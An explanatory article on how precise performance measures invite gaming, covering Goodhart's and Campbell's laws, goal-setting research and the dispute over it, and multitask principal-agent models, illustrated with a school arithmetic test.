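# When precise performance measures backfire: the tradeoff between goal clarity and gaming of the metric

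## What does it mean to make a goal precise, and how can that backfire?

Performance measurement is the practice of judging work by numbers, such as test scores for schools, waiting times for hospitals or crimes solved for police forces. A number gives workers a definite target and lets outsiders see whether they reached it. But workers may also raise the number in ways that don't serve the purpose behind it, or stop asking what that purpose requires. Sociologists, psychologists and economists have written about this tradeoff since at least the 1940s, and its best-known summary is an adage called Goodhart's law.

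Suppose a local education authority wants the children at a primary school to learn to calculate accurately and to reason through unfamiliar problems. Arithmetic is easier to test than reasoning, so every June the authority gives each class a test of 100 arithmetic questions and judges the teacher by the class average.

### The basic terms

The *goal* is what the authority wants to bring about, here children who can calculate and reason, whether or not anyone can put a number on it. The *measure* is the number the authority uses to judge progress toward the goal, here the class average. Other writers call it a metric, an index or an indicator. A *target* is the level of the measure that the authority expects a teacher to reach, say 70 out of 100. Economists call the authority the *principal*, because it sets and rewards the task, and the teacher the *agent*, because the teacher carries it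 out. The principal usually cannot watch the agent at work. An authority with two hundred schools sees the June averages but very little of the lessons behind them.

*Gaming* means raising the measure in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. A teacher is gaming if she corrects her pupils' answers after they hand in the paper, or if she drills the exact wording of questions that come up every year. Gaming need not be dishonest. An hour of long division helps children who cannot divide, but if it replaces the only lesson in which they had to reason, the average goes up and the goal may be served less well. The *alignment* of a measure is how closely the actions that raise it match the actions that serve the goal. The June paper is well aligned with teaching children to calculate but poorly aligned with teaching them to reason.

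Some of the variation in the average score is *noise*, meaning that the effort of the agent, here the teacher, did not cause it. Half the class may have flu in the week of the test, or the questions may happen to suit what the children did in May. Noise matters when pay depends on the score, because most people are *risk-averse*, so they would take a certain $1,000 over a coin toss between $2,000 and nothing. If a teacher will accept the toss only when it pays $150 more on average, that $150 is her *risk premium*. An authority that ties her pay to a noisy average has to pay her a premium for that risk.

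### Four meanings of "clarity"

People who ask for clearer goals at the school could be asking for any of four changes.

They may want the authority to spell out the purpose. If the stated goal is "a good education in mathematics", teachers can disagree about what success would look like. They have much less room to disagree if the authority changes it to "By eleven, every child can work with fractions, and can explain why a method works on an unfamiliar problem". *Goal clarity* is how little room a stated goal leaves for different readings of what counts as success. The new goal is clear even though the part about explaining a method has no number attached. The authority can reword the goal without changing the June paper, the rewards or what teachers know about them.

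An authority can make its measure more precise without changing its stated goal or its incentives. Suppose an inspector used to visit each class and grade its mathematics as weak, fair or good, and two inspectors often disagreed. The authority replaces the inspector with a hundred-question test and an answer key, so that any two markers reach the same score. It keeps its statement of purpose, gives teachers the same notice, and pays as much for a high score as it used to pay for a "good". The test is more precise but may well be a worse guide to the goal, because an inspector could listen to a child explain something.

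Or they may want results to count for more. *Incentive strength* is how much the agent's reward changes when the measure changes by one unit. If the authority only reads the averages, the incentive strength is zero. If it pays teachers $20 for each point, the strength is $20 a point. It could raise that to $200 without changing any of the questions.

The remaining change is in what teachers know in advance. The authority could publish the format and ten years of past papers in September, or it could say only that there will be a mathematics test in June. The test, the bonus and the purpose would be the same either way. *Opacity* is when a principal deliberately leaves the agent unsure which measures will count, or how much.

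The authority can adjust each of these separately on paper, but real organisations find them harder to keep apart, especially the measure and the reward. Robert Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996) distinguishes motivational measurement, which is meant to change what people do, from informational measurement, which is meant to help managers learn about the work. When managers measure to learn, they want people to behave as if nobody were measuring them. Austin argues that managers can use the same figure for either purpose. A report that a software project is running late may help a manager decide who gets a raise, how to redesign the process, or whether to add staff. The June average could likewise decide a bonus or show which topics the class found hard.

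Managers can rarely guarantee how others will use a figure later, though, and staff know it. Austin argues that unless trust is unusually high, people will assume that any available number may end up in their evaluation, and will prepare for that. So even if an authority sets the bonus at zero, teachers may still expect to be judged on the measure. The strength of the incentive depends as much on what teachers expect as on what the authority has announced.

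The public management scholar Robert Behn, in *Why Measure Performance*, lists eight uses managers have for performance measures: to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve. He concludes that no single measure suits all eight. For example, a test that is adequate for finding out which children cannot divide may be a bad basis for setting their teacher's pay.

### Three ways it can backfire

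The most familiar harm is that people shift effort toward whatever is measured. For example, a teacher with five hours of mathematics a week might spend three on arithmetic and two on reasoning, then raise arithmetic to four and a half once her students are tested on it. She may do this knowingly and regret it. Economists explain her choice with a model in which an agent divides effort among several tasks, only some of which can be measured.

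The score can also replace the goal as a motive. A teacher who took the job because she wanted children to understand fractions finds, some years later, that she wants a score of 74. If the authority abolished the June exam, a teacher who had only changed how she divided her teaching time would go back to teaching reasoning, but this teacher might see no reason to. Researchers call treating the measure as if it were the goal *surrogation*.

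The third harm is that people stop interpreting the goal for themselves. Say a teacher notices that several children are getting right answers with a trick that will fail once they meet negative numbers, which aren't on the June paper. She would once have asked what being able to calculate really involves, and changed the next lesson. Now she has a list of a hundred question types, assumes it is complete, and moves on. She would do this even without a bonus or any attachment to the score. The principal could never have written down everything that matters, and was relying on her to fill the gaps, which she no longer does.

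### How the idea developed

V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, published in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1956, was an early statement of the problem, but not the first. Later reviews pair it with work by Robert Merton from 1940 and Chris Argyris from 1952, and the journal's first issue had carried Joseph Berliner's study of how Soviet firms responded to their plans. According to Ridgway, researchers in the Soviet Union had concluded by 1940 that no single number was enough to judge a firm.

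Ridgway sorted measures into single, multiple and composite ones, and found problems with each. The accounting professor James Martin lists Ridgway's cases in a summary. In one, a public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews and placed very few applicants. In another, a law enforcement agency set its investigators a quota of eight cases a month. Near the end of each month, they picked quick, easy cases while more urgent ones waited.

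The obvious remedy is to measure more things, as the management writer Peter Drucker had recommended in 1954 with a list that ranged from market standing to public responsibility. Ridgway objected that several measures leave the individual to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. If arithmetic and reasoning were scored separately, the teacher would have to guess how many points of one the authority would trade for a point of the other.

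A composite measure removes the guesswork because the principal fixes the weights and adds everything into a single figure. But Ridgway reported that when the US Air Force tried one, morale fell, crews became antagonistic toward each other and communication was distorted. He based his argument on a handful of cases and called for more research. Later writers most often quote his warning, cited by Austin, that people probably read even purely informational measures, with no reward attached, as "definitions of the important aspects" of their job.

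The psychologist Donald Campbell extended the argument from organisations to public policy in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He proposed what he called two pessimistic laws. The more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt it, and the more apt the indicator is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

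Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both problems. Officers could make the rate look better than it was by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also distort justice by bargaining with a burglar they had caught in the act, who got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that some of these confessions were false.

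Another of Campbell's cases resembles the imaginary school. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a better score on that test, and the wording of the contract gave them some support. Campbell thought such tests may be valuable indicators of what children have learned under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the aim of the teaching. He took his evidence seriously, though he admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

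Goodhart's law comes from central banking. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country chose the count that had moved most steadily with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals could explain some of that, but the breakdown looked worst for the count each country had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, remarked that any regularity seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", with some limited observation and no deeper theory behind it.

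Campbell's statement claims more than Goodhart's, though writers often treat the two as interchangeable. Goodhart was talking about whether a government could still use a relationship between two quantities to guide policy. Applied to the school, his remark means that a class average of 74 no longer corresponds to the same level of learning as it did before the authority began to use it. This can happen for several statistical reasons, some of which involve no cheating. Campbell would add that the lessons themselves have got worse. Goodhart later added that authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate, to claim a success.

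The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Drawing on Keith Hoskin, she wrote in a 1997 article about audit in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version drops Goodhart's "tend to", and "target" now means roughly anything that people have a reason to push up. It also doesn't mention the goal, and people can make progress toward the goal even as the measure stops being a good one. After a few years of the June paper, the averages might exaggerate how well the children calculate, but the children might still calculate better than they used to.

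*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, by the management scholar Steven Kerr (1975, updated 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted to pay surgical claims accurately. It tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers mostly kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual raise also barely rewarded good work. Outstanding employees got 5 percent, nearly everyone else got 4, and even gross negligence earned 3, but three absences or late arrivals within six months cost an employee the whole raise. The company got good attendance because attendance affected the raise far more than the quality of work did.

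Kerr's cases illustrate the problem, but few of them let us compare results under different incentives. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who assessed the competence of elderly or disabled people earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 otherwise. Of 598 proceedings in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The higher fee seems to have encouraged such findings, but we can't tell how many of the 570 it explains without figures from a county that paid a flat fee.

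Kerr's argument also extends beyond numerical measures. He lists a fascination with "objective" criteria first among the causes of bad reward systems, followed by too much weight on whatever is easy to see. But some of his examples involve no faulty measure, and in one of them voters reward vagueness. They say they want candidates to set out operative goals, which specify where the money will come from and what will have to wait, but they withhold their votes from candidates who do. Kerr observes that most politicians prefer to speak in general terms until after the election.

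## What do precise goals achieve, and where does that evidence stop?

Managers had good reasons to keep setting precise goals despite these warnings. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run hundreds of experiments comparing people given a number to reach with people told only to "do your best". The people with the number usually achieve more. Even *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), the best-known attack on precise goals, calls these results clear.

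### Goal-setting theory

The psychologist Edwin Locke set out goal-setting theory in 1968 and later developed it with Gary Latham. The theory predicts that hard goals lead to better performance than easy ones, provided people accept them, and that specific, hard goals lead to better performance than general goals, "do your best" or no goal at all. Locke and Latham usually use "goal" to mean a target, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions.

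Locke and Latham think a target works in four ways. It directs attention, so a salesperson with a quota of 50 subscriptions spends less of the day tidying her files. It raises her effort, because she can see the gap between the 31 she has sold and the 50 she needs. It keeps her going for longer, and it gives her a reason to look for a better method, such as ringing former subscribers first. If her manager had said "do your best", she could have decided that 31 was her best. *Make or break* recently reported two experiments on mental effort in which people worked harder, persisted longer and got more answers right when the goal was more challenging, but also felt more stress.

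The theory holds only if the person is committed to the target, is able to reach it and has no conflicting goals. Locke and Latham wrote in 2006 that, within those limits, performance rises in a straight line with the difficulty of the goal. People also need feedback, since a salesperson who can't tell whether she has sold 31 or 45 doesn't know how much harder to work.

*A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance* (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987) pooled studies from 1966 to 1984 to estimate how much goals affect performance. It expressed each result as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In 70 studies with 7,407 people, those with hard goals outperformed those with easy goals by 0.58. In 49 studies with 5,844 people, those with specific, hard goals outperformed those with vague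 goals or none by 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.44 means that the average person with a specific, hard goal does better than about 67 percent of people with vague goals or none.

In the three studies that gave everyone a specific, hard goal but told only some of them how they were doing, those with feedback did much better (an effect size of 0.87), though the studies had only 170 people in total. Mento and colleagues wrote that if any findings about organisations might one day count as scientific laws, the results as a whole were serious candidates.

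They also converted the effects into productivity gains, treating one standard deviation as a fifth of average output. The gains were about 12 percent for hard goals over easy ones and 9 percent for specific, hard goals over vague ones. The second gain is probably smaller than 9 percent in a workplace. The effect of specific, hard goals was 0.57 standard deviations in laboratories but only 0.35 in workplaces and other field settings, which converts to 7 percent. Most of the studies were also published, and journals are more likely to publish an experiment that worked.

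None of these figures isolates the benefit of precision. A salesperson whose manager says "sell 50" has a goal that is both more specific and more demanding than that of a colleague whose manager says "do your best". Separating the two effects would require comparing "sell 50" with a goal that is equally demanding but vague, such as "sell far more than you usually do". Mento and colleagues combined specificity and difficulty in a single comparison. Since hard goals beat easy ones by at least as much, difficulty may account for a good part of the 0.44.

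A precise target that is too easy could even hold people back. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, many of whom aimed to earn twice the cost of renting the cab for a shift. On rainy days, when more people wanted a cab, they reached that figure sooner and went home. The researchers didn't assign the targets at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it illustrates how people can stop working once they reach a target.

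Researchers in sport have compared specific and vague goals more directly. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (Williamson et al., 2022) pooled 27 studies. The overall effect, as reported in *Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses* (2025), was 0.47, close to the 1987 figure. Specific goals had an effect of 0.37 and non-specific goals 0.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. We can't conclude that vague goals are better, but there is no sign here that precision helps.

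The type of goal seems to have mattered more. Goals about technique, such as keeping a high elbow in each swimming stroke, had an effect of 1.36. Goals about reaching a personal standard, such as a certain time, had an effect of 0.44, and goals about winning had almost none, at 0.09. This may be because a swimmer controls her elbow directly, while winning also depends on her competitors.

Exercise research has similar findings. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for the professional body Exercise and Sports Science Australia, reports a meta-analysis in which people with any goal became more active than people with none, whether the goal was specific or vague. Most participants had not been active enough beforehand. The statement notes that this fits goal-setting theory, which advises against specific performance goals for people who are new to a complex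 task.

Targets are harder to justify for complex tasks because people still have to find out what works. Unlike someone doing sit-ups, who only has to do more of them, someone learning to direct air traffic has to try different methods, most of which will lower her score at first. In a 1989 experiment that Locke and Latham themselves have described, a performance target interfered with learning a simulated air traffic control task. In other experiments on complex tasks, people with specific, challenging targets did no better than people told to "do your best", and sometimes did worse.

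The experiments also leave out most of the problem that worried Ridgway and Campbell. Typical tasks included solving anagrams, sewing, drilling and welding. When an experimenter wants anagrams solved and counts how many are solved, the measure matches the goal almost perfectly. The results show that people respond to a target, but not what happens when the measure leaves out part of what the principal wants.

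### Measures as a way to communicate priorities

A performance measure can also help someone who already works as hard as she can, because organisations have many goals and staff may not know which matters most. Ridgway worried that staff read measures as definitions of what is important in their job. The economist Pascal Courty built a model in which measures are useful because staff read them that way.

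Courty (1997), in *Strategy Communication and Measurement Systems*, imagines an organisation whose head office knows how much each kind of project is worth but can't see which projects are available to a local manager. The manager can see them but doesn't know what they are worth to the organisation. Explaining everything to each other would be impractical, so head office gives her several measures, puts a weight on each, and asks her to maximise the weighted total. Courty assumes at first that she does so willingly, without a bonus. Only the relative weights matter, because doubling all of them would not change her decisions.

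Suppose the education authority tests both arithmetic and reasoning, and each teacher can see which kinds of lesson her class is ready for. An hour of drill adds one point in arithmetic and is worth 1 to the authority. An hour of puzzles adds one point in reasoning and is worth 3. An hour planning the budget for a school trip adds one point on each test but is worth 7, because the children learn to use the two skills together.

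The authority can choose only one weight for arithmetic and one for reasoning. If the three kinds of lesson are equally common, the weights with the smallest total squared error are 2 for arithmetic and 4 for reasoning. A teacher who follows them will value drill at 2, puzzles at 4 and the budget lesson at 6. She will still spend somewhat too much time on drill and puzzles and too little on budgets. But she will know that the authority cares twice as much about a point in reasoning as about a point in arithmetic, which she could not have worked out from her own classroom. With only three kinds of lesson, the authority could have sent her a list of values instead, but most jobs involve far too many kinds of decision to list.

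Courty's general result has the same form. To a first approximation, the best weights are the coefficients from a statistical regression:

λ = (E[mm′])⁻¹ E[mv]

Here λ is the list of weights, m lists how much each measure would rise with a little more investment in a project, v is how much the project's value would rise, and E is an average over the projects the manager might meet. A measure deserves a large weight if it predicts value well once we account for the other measures. A measure that closely tracks value may still deserve little weight if another measure already captures the same thing.

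Head office sets only a few weights, so they can't guide every one of the manager's many decisions correctly. They help most when she knows a lot that head office doesn't, and when gains on the measures are a good guide to gains in value. Courty proposes ways to test this theory but doesn't report a test. The theory would explain why organisations spend so much on measuring performance even though they usually tie only a small part of pay to the results.

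### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

In 2009, Ordóñez and colleagues argued that researchers had exaggerated the benefits of goal setting and largely ignored the harm. They compared it to a prescription drug that managers were using as if it came over the counter, and claimed that in many situations the damage outweighs the benefits. Their charges rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Charge | Experiments | Other evidence |
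|---|---|---|
| People neglect whatever the target leaves out | Students with a target for one kind of error in a text were less likely to correct both kinds | Safety checks on the Ford Pinto; Enron's revenue targets |
| People sacrifice quality for quantity | With hard targets for both in a stock-picking task, people let quality slip | None |
| Managers think too short-term | None | Firms that issued quarterly earnings reports more often tended to invest less in research |
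| People take bigger risks | People with hard targets chose riskier gambles, and negotiators with targets reached more deadlocks | Continental Illinois, a bank that bought risky loans to meet a lending target |
| People cheat | Students with targets made more false reports | Sears, Bausch and Lomb |
| Failure damages confidence | A hard target on an attention or intelligence test raised scores but left people doubting their abilities | None |
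| Company culture suffers | None | The critics' own conjecture |

The experiments are good evidence that these harms can happen, but much weaker evidence of how common or how large they are in companies. The critics acknowledged later that year that they could not yet say when managers should set targets and when they should abandon them. So their claim that the damage often outweighs the benefits went further than their evidence.

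The company stories vary in quality, and Sears is one of the better ones. In the early 1990s, it set its car repair staff a quota of $147 an hour. Staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs, and the chairman admitted that the company's way of setting goals had "created an environment where mistakes did occur".

The critics' later example of General Motors is weaker. In 2002 the company had 28.2 percent of the American market for cars and light trucks and set a target of 29 percent. Executives wore pins with the number on them, and the company expanded its interest-free loans to win buyers, which reduced its profits. But we don't know what General Motors would have done without the target. The critics also picked companies that had run into trouble. To judge how dangerous such targets are, we would need to know how many other companies set similar ones and were not harmed.

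Locke and Latham (2009), in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?*, complained that the case against goals was "largely anecdotes" and called the critics reporters with an axe to grind. They added that they had been among the first to warn of the dangers. They acknowledged an experiment on cheating but asked whether its result was typical.

Two of the critics, Schweitzer and Ordóñez, had run that experiment with Douma in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004). In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. One group of 57 were told to do their best. Another 44 had a target of nine words a round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. The remaining 53 had the same target and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it.

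Afterwards the students checked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words. Those with a paid target took their earnings from an envelope of fourteen $1 bills and returned the rest. Everyone put their workbook and answer sheet into separate sealed boxes, so a false claim looked impossible to detect. But an extra round at the end had given each student different letters, which appeared on both documents, so the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet without identifying the student.

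| | Do your best | Target only | Target and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Rounds with nine or more valid words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who made at least one false claim | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims after exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

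A manager who saw only the answer sheets would think that the paid target had raised the success rate by 20 percentage points over "do your best". According to the workbooks, the rise was 12 points. Even that may overstate the target's effect, since the differences in the average number of words were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspected that the one-minute limit had left students little room to gain by persisting.

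Most students reported honestly, and those who didn't were usually close to the target. Carelessness can't explain the pattern, because careless students would also have failed to claim rounds in which they had succeeded. In both groups with a target, students made that mistake significantly less often than they falsely claimed success, relative to the opportunities for each. Only one student took a dollar without first ticking a box to claim it, so the students weren't simply grabbing money either.

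The evidence is stronger for the paid target than for the unpaid one. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. On those tests, students with an unpaid target made significantly more false claims than those told to "do your best", but only barely (p = 0.041 and 0.048). The more usual two-sided tests would roughly double those p-values, putting them above 0.05, the conventional limit. The difference between the paid and unpaid targets wasn't significant either. So it remains uncertain how much an unpaid target tempts people to lie.

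*On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics' reply to Locke and Latham, conceded that the cheating result was not typical. But it argued that most laboratory studies of goal setting use tasks that leave people no opportunity to cheat, take dangerous risks or neglect something the experimenter isn't measuring. Hundreds of such studies could find no harm even if harm were common in workplaces. The older experiments are therefore little reassurance, though the argument doesn't show how common the harm is. Schweitzer and colleagues had themselves suggested that targets might not increase cheating much where other people can see the work. Latham and Locke's further response, *Science and Ethics*, appeared in the same issue of the journal.

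Locke and Latham predict better performance only if a person has no conflicting goals, and much of the disagreement is about that condition. A mechanic at Sears was supposed to bring in $147 an hour and also to repair only what was broken, and on a slow day he could not do both. His case falls outside the theory, so it does not refute it. But most jobs are closer to his, with goals that can conflict, than to a task like making words out of seven letters.

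## Why does effort move toward what is measured?

The quota at Sears covered only one part of a mechanic's job. Economists' older models of pay could not describe his situation because they assumed a worker with a single task. In these models, a stronger reward brings more effort but also makes the worker's pay depend more on chance, so the employer has to pay a larger risk premium. The models imply that employers with good measures of output should usually tie pay to them, yet many pay a fixed wage.

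Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this shift in effort by modeling a worker with several tasks. Rewarding one task also draws attention away from the others. Their example was a dispute over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

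### Two tasks that compete

Take the teacher at the imaginary school, who spends three hours a week on arithmetic and two on reasoning while she is on a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like their work up to a point, so she does these five hours without a bonus, and a sixth would be a burden. Let a₁ be the hours of arithmetic she adds to her usual three, and a₂ the hours of reasoning she adds to her usual two. Either is negative if she cuts back. A simple formula for what it costs her to depart from her routine is:

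cost = ½a₁² + ½a₂² + k·a₁a₂

Here k is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how much the tasks compete. If k is 0, extra arithmetic doesn't make reasoning lessons any more tiring. If k is 1, how tiring the work is depends only on the total hours spent on both.

Now the authority pays her b for each point on the June average, and each extra hour of arithmetic adds one point. She adds arithmetic until the burden of a little more equals the reward:

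a₁ + k·a₂ = b

Reasoning earns her nothing, so she adjusts it until a little more would be neither a burden nor a pleasure:

a₂ + k·a₁ = 0

Solving the two equations together gives her response to the bonus:

a₁ = b/(1 − k²) and a₂ = −kb/(1 − k²)

With k = ½ and b = ¾, she adds an hour of arithmetic and drops half an hour of reasoning, so she works five and a half hours instead of five. Supporters of the bonus hoped it would make her work harder and opponents feared she would teach less reasoning, and both were right. She may still care about reasoning, but the extra arithmetic has made every further hour more tiring, and she can cut reasoning without losing pay.

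Whether the authority gains depends on what it thinks reasoning is worth. Say an hour of arithmetic is worth 1 to the authority and an hour of reasoning is worth v. If v is 3, the bonus gains the authority 1 and loses it 1.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for the general case, and with this cost formula their result becomes:

b* = (1 − kv) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Here r measures how strongly she dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the average. The denominator comes from the older theory, in which more noise or a stronger dislike of risk calls for a weaker reward, while the numerator is new. With k = ½ and no noise, the best reward is ½ if reasoning is worth as much as arithmetic, and zero if reasoning is worth twice as much.

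If reasoning is worth three times as much, the formula gives −½, which means the teacher is fined for every point the children score. But the teacher could avoid the fine by telling them to leave questions blank. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when people can freely lower their own scores, the principal may do best to offer no reward at all, even if the measure is perfectly reliable and the work it measures is useful.

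The result reverses if the tasks help each other. Perhaps children who divide quickly are easier to teach to reason, so that k is −½. The authority should then pay 1.5 per point when there is no noise, more than an hour of arithmetic is worth by itself, because the bonus also brings extra reasoning lessons. So before tying pay to a measure, a principal needs to know what other work the agent does and whether the new effort will reduce it. A textbook from Saylor Academy adds that when tasks compete, a principal who strengthens the reward for one should usually strengthen the rewards for the others. The principal can do this only if it can measure those other tasks.

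### Why a flat salary can be best

When k is 1, an hour of either task tires the teacher equally, so if arithmetic earned her $10 an hour and reasoning $9, she would spend all her time on arithmetic. She will do both only if they pay the same at the margin, which economists call the equal compensation principle. The authority pays nothing extra for reasoning because it can't measure it, so to keep her teaching both, it has to pay nothing extra for arithmetic either.

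Under a flat salary, she still teaches the five hours she is happy to teach, and since she is indifferent between the two subjects, she is willing to divide the time however the authority asks. Goal clarity is therefore useful. The authority can ask for three hours of one subject and two of the other, and she has no reason to refuse unless it adds a bonus, however small, for the arithmetic score.

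Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the argument to home remodelling. Builders often finish late, which can make the owner miserable. A contract could easily include a bonus for finishing on time, but few do. The owner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which she can't write into a contract, and a builder with a deadline bonus would skimp on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without this unmeasured care, and time spent on it competes fully with time spent on speed, the best contract pays a fixed sum even to a builder who doesn't mind risk. Deadline clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. Another explanation Holmstrom and Milgrom mention is that homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would cancel the deadline.

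Nobody expects a real teacher to stop teaching reasoning for a bonus of a few cents. The model predicts this because it assumes that k is exactly 1 and that she has no preference of her own. If k is a little below 1, a small bonus shifts her effort only a little, and the best reward may be weak instead of zero. The more general claim depends less on these assumptions. It says that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for every other task that competes with it.

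Fast-food chains offer some support for the theory. At the time, McDonald's, Burger King and similar companies owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The theory attributes this difference in incentives to who owns the restaurant's future value, which is hard to measure from year to year. A franchisee who lets the restaurant run down loses her own money, whereas a hired manager on a large commission could raise this year's sales at the company's expense. However, the chains decided which restaurants to franchise, so other differences between the restaurants may also matter.

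A principal can also reorganise the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it may be better to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. The school could have one teacher for arithmetic, with a large bonus, and another for reasoning, on a salary. The principal can also remove whatever competes for the agent's time, as an office does when it bans personal phone calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies partly in this way, as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward. But some tasks can't be divided between workers, such as assembling a clock quickly and assembling it carefully.

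### Measures that capture part of the goal

In the model so far, the test measures arithmetic fully and reasoning not at all, but most measures capture a mixture of things. A word problem takes both skills, and children may earn some marks by memorising the test's layout. The economists George Baker, in 1992, and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, in 1994, developed models that can handle such mixtures. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a measure by its distortion and its risk. Low distortion is what we have been calling good alignment.

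Four definitions set up the model:

- The value of the work to the principal is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are what a unit of each kind of effort is worth.
- The measure is g·a plus noise, where g₁ and g₂ are how much a unit of each kind of effort raises the score.
- Pay is a fixed sum plus b times the measure.
- Effort costs the agent ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²), which is the earlier cost formula with k = 0.

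The agent considers only her pay and the cost of her effort. A further unit of a₁ earns her b·g₁ and costs her a₁, so she raises a₁ until the two are equal, and does the same for a₂. Her effort is therefore a = b·g. The principal's values, f, do not appear in her choice. If f and g point in different directions, a larger b makes her work harder in the direction of g.

The principal wants the largest surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the cost of effort and the risk premium. The pay itself drops out, because it only moves money from one party to the other. The risk premium is ½rb²σ², and putting in her choice of effort gives:

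surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² − ½rb²σ²

Raising b brings in more value at a steady rate, but the two costs grow with its square. They balance at:

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

and the surplus is then:

½(f·g)² / (|g|² + rσ²)

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, credits these formulas to Feltham and Xie.

### Trading precision against alignment

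Suppose the authority values arithmetic and reasoning equally, so f = (1, 1). If it could see the teacher's effort and pay for it directly, she would put one unit into each. That would be worth 2 and cost 1, leaving a surplus of 1, and no measure can produce a larger one.

The authority can choose between two measures. The June arithmetic test, with g = (1, 0), has no noise in this example but does not measure reasoning. A broad assessment, with g = (1, 1), gives both skills their proper weight, but two assessors may disagree about the same class. How much that disagreement matters depends on rσ², her dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of the noise.

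| Measure | Best reward b* | Effort on arithmetic | Effort on reasoning | Value | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic test, no noise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Broad assessment, rσ² = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Broad assessment, rσ² = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Broad assessment, rσ² = 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.4 |

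The authority should switch from the precise test to the vaguer assessment when rσ² = 1, but keep the test when rσ² = 3, even though the bonus then produces no effort on reasoning. The two are equally good when rσ² = 2. As the noise grows, the authority weakens the reward to reduce the risk premium, so the teacher does less of everything.

Budde separates the two effects by writing the surplus as the best possible surplus multiplied by two scores between 0 and 1, one for alignment and one for precision. The alignment score is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The arithmetic test is at 45 degrees to the goal, so its alignment score is ½, and its precision score is 1. At rσ² = 1, the broad assessment scores 1 for alignment and ⅔ for precision.

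The more valuable the part of the job that the arithmetic test misses, the more noise the authority should accept in a measure that includes it. If reasoning is worth three times as much as arithmetic, f is (1, 3) and the best possible surplus is 5. The arithmetic test still yields only 0.5. The broad assessment now gives reasoning too little weight, but it yields a higher surplus than the test as long as rσ² is below 14.

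We can add cheating to the model as a third kind of effort. Suppose the teacher can also correct the children's answers after they hand in the paper. This raises the average as much as good teaching and takes as much effort, but it is worth nothing to the authority. Then f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1) for the arithmetic test. The best reward falls from 1 to 0.5 and the surplus from 0.5 to 0.25, even though there is still no noise.

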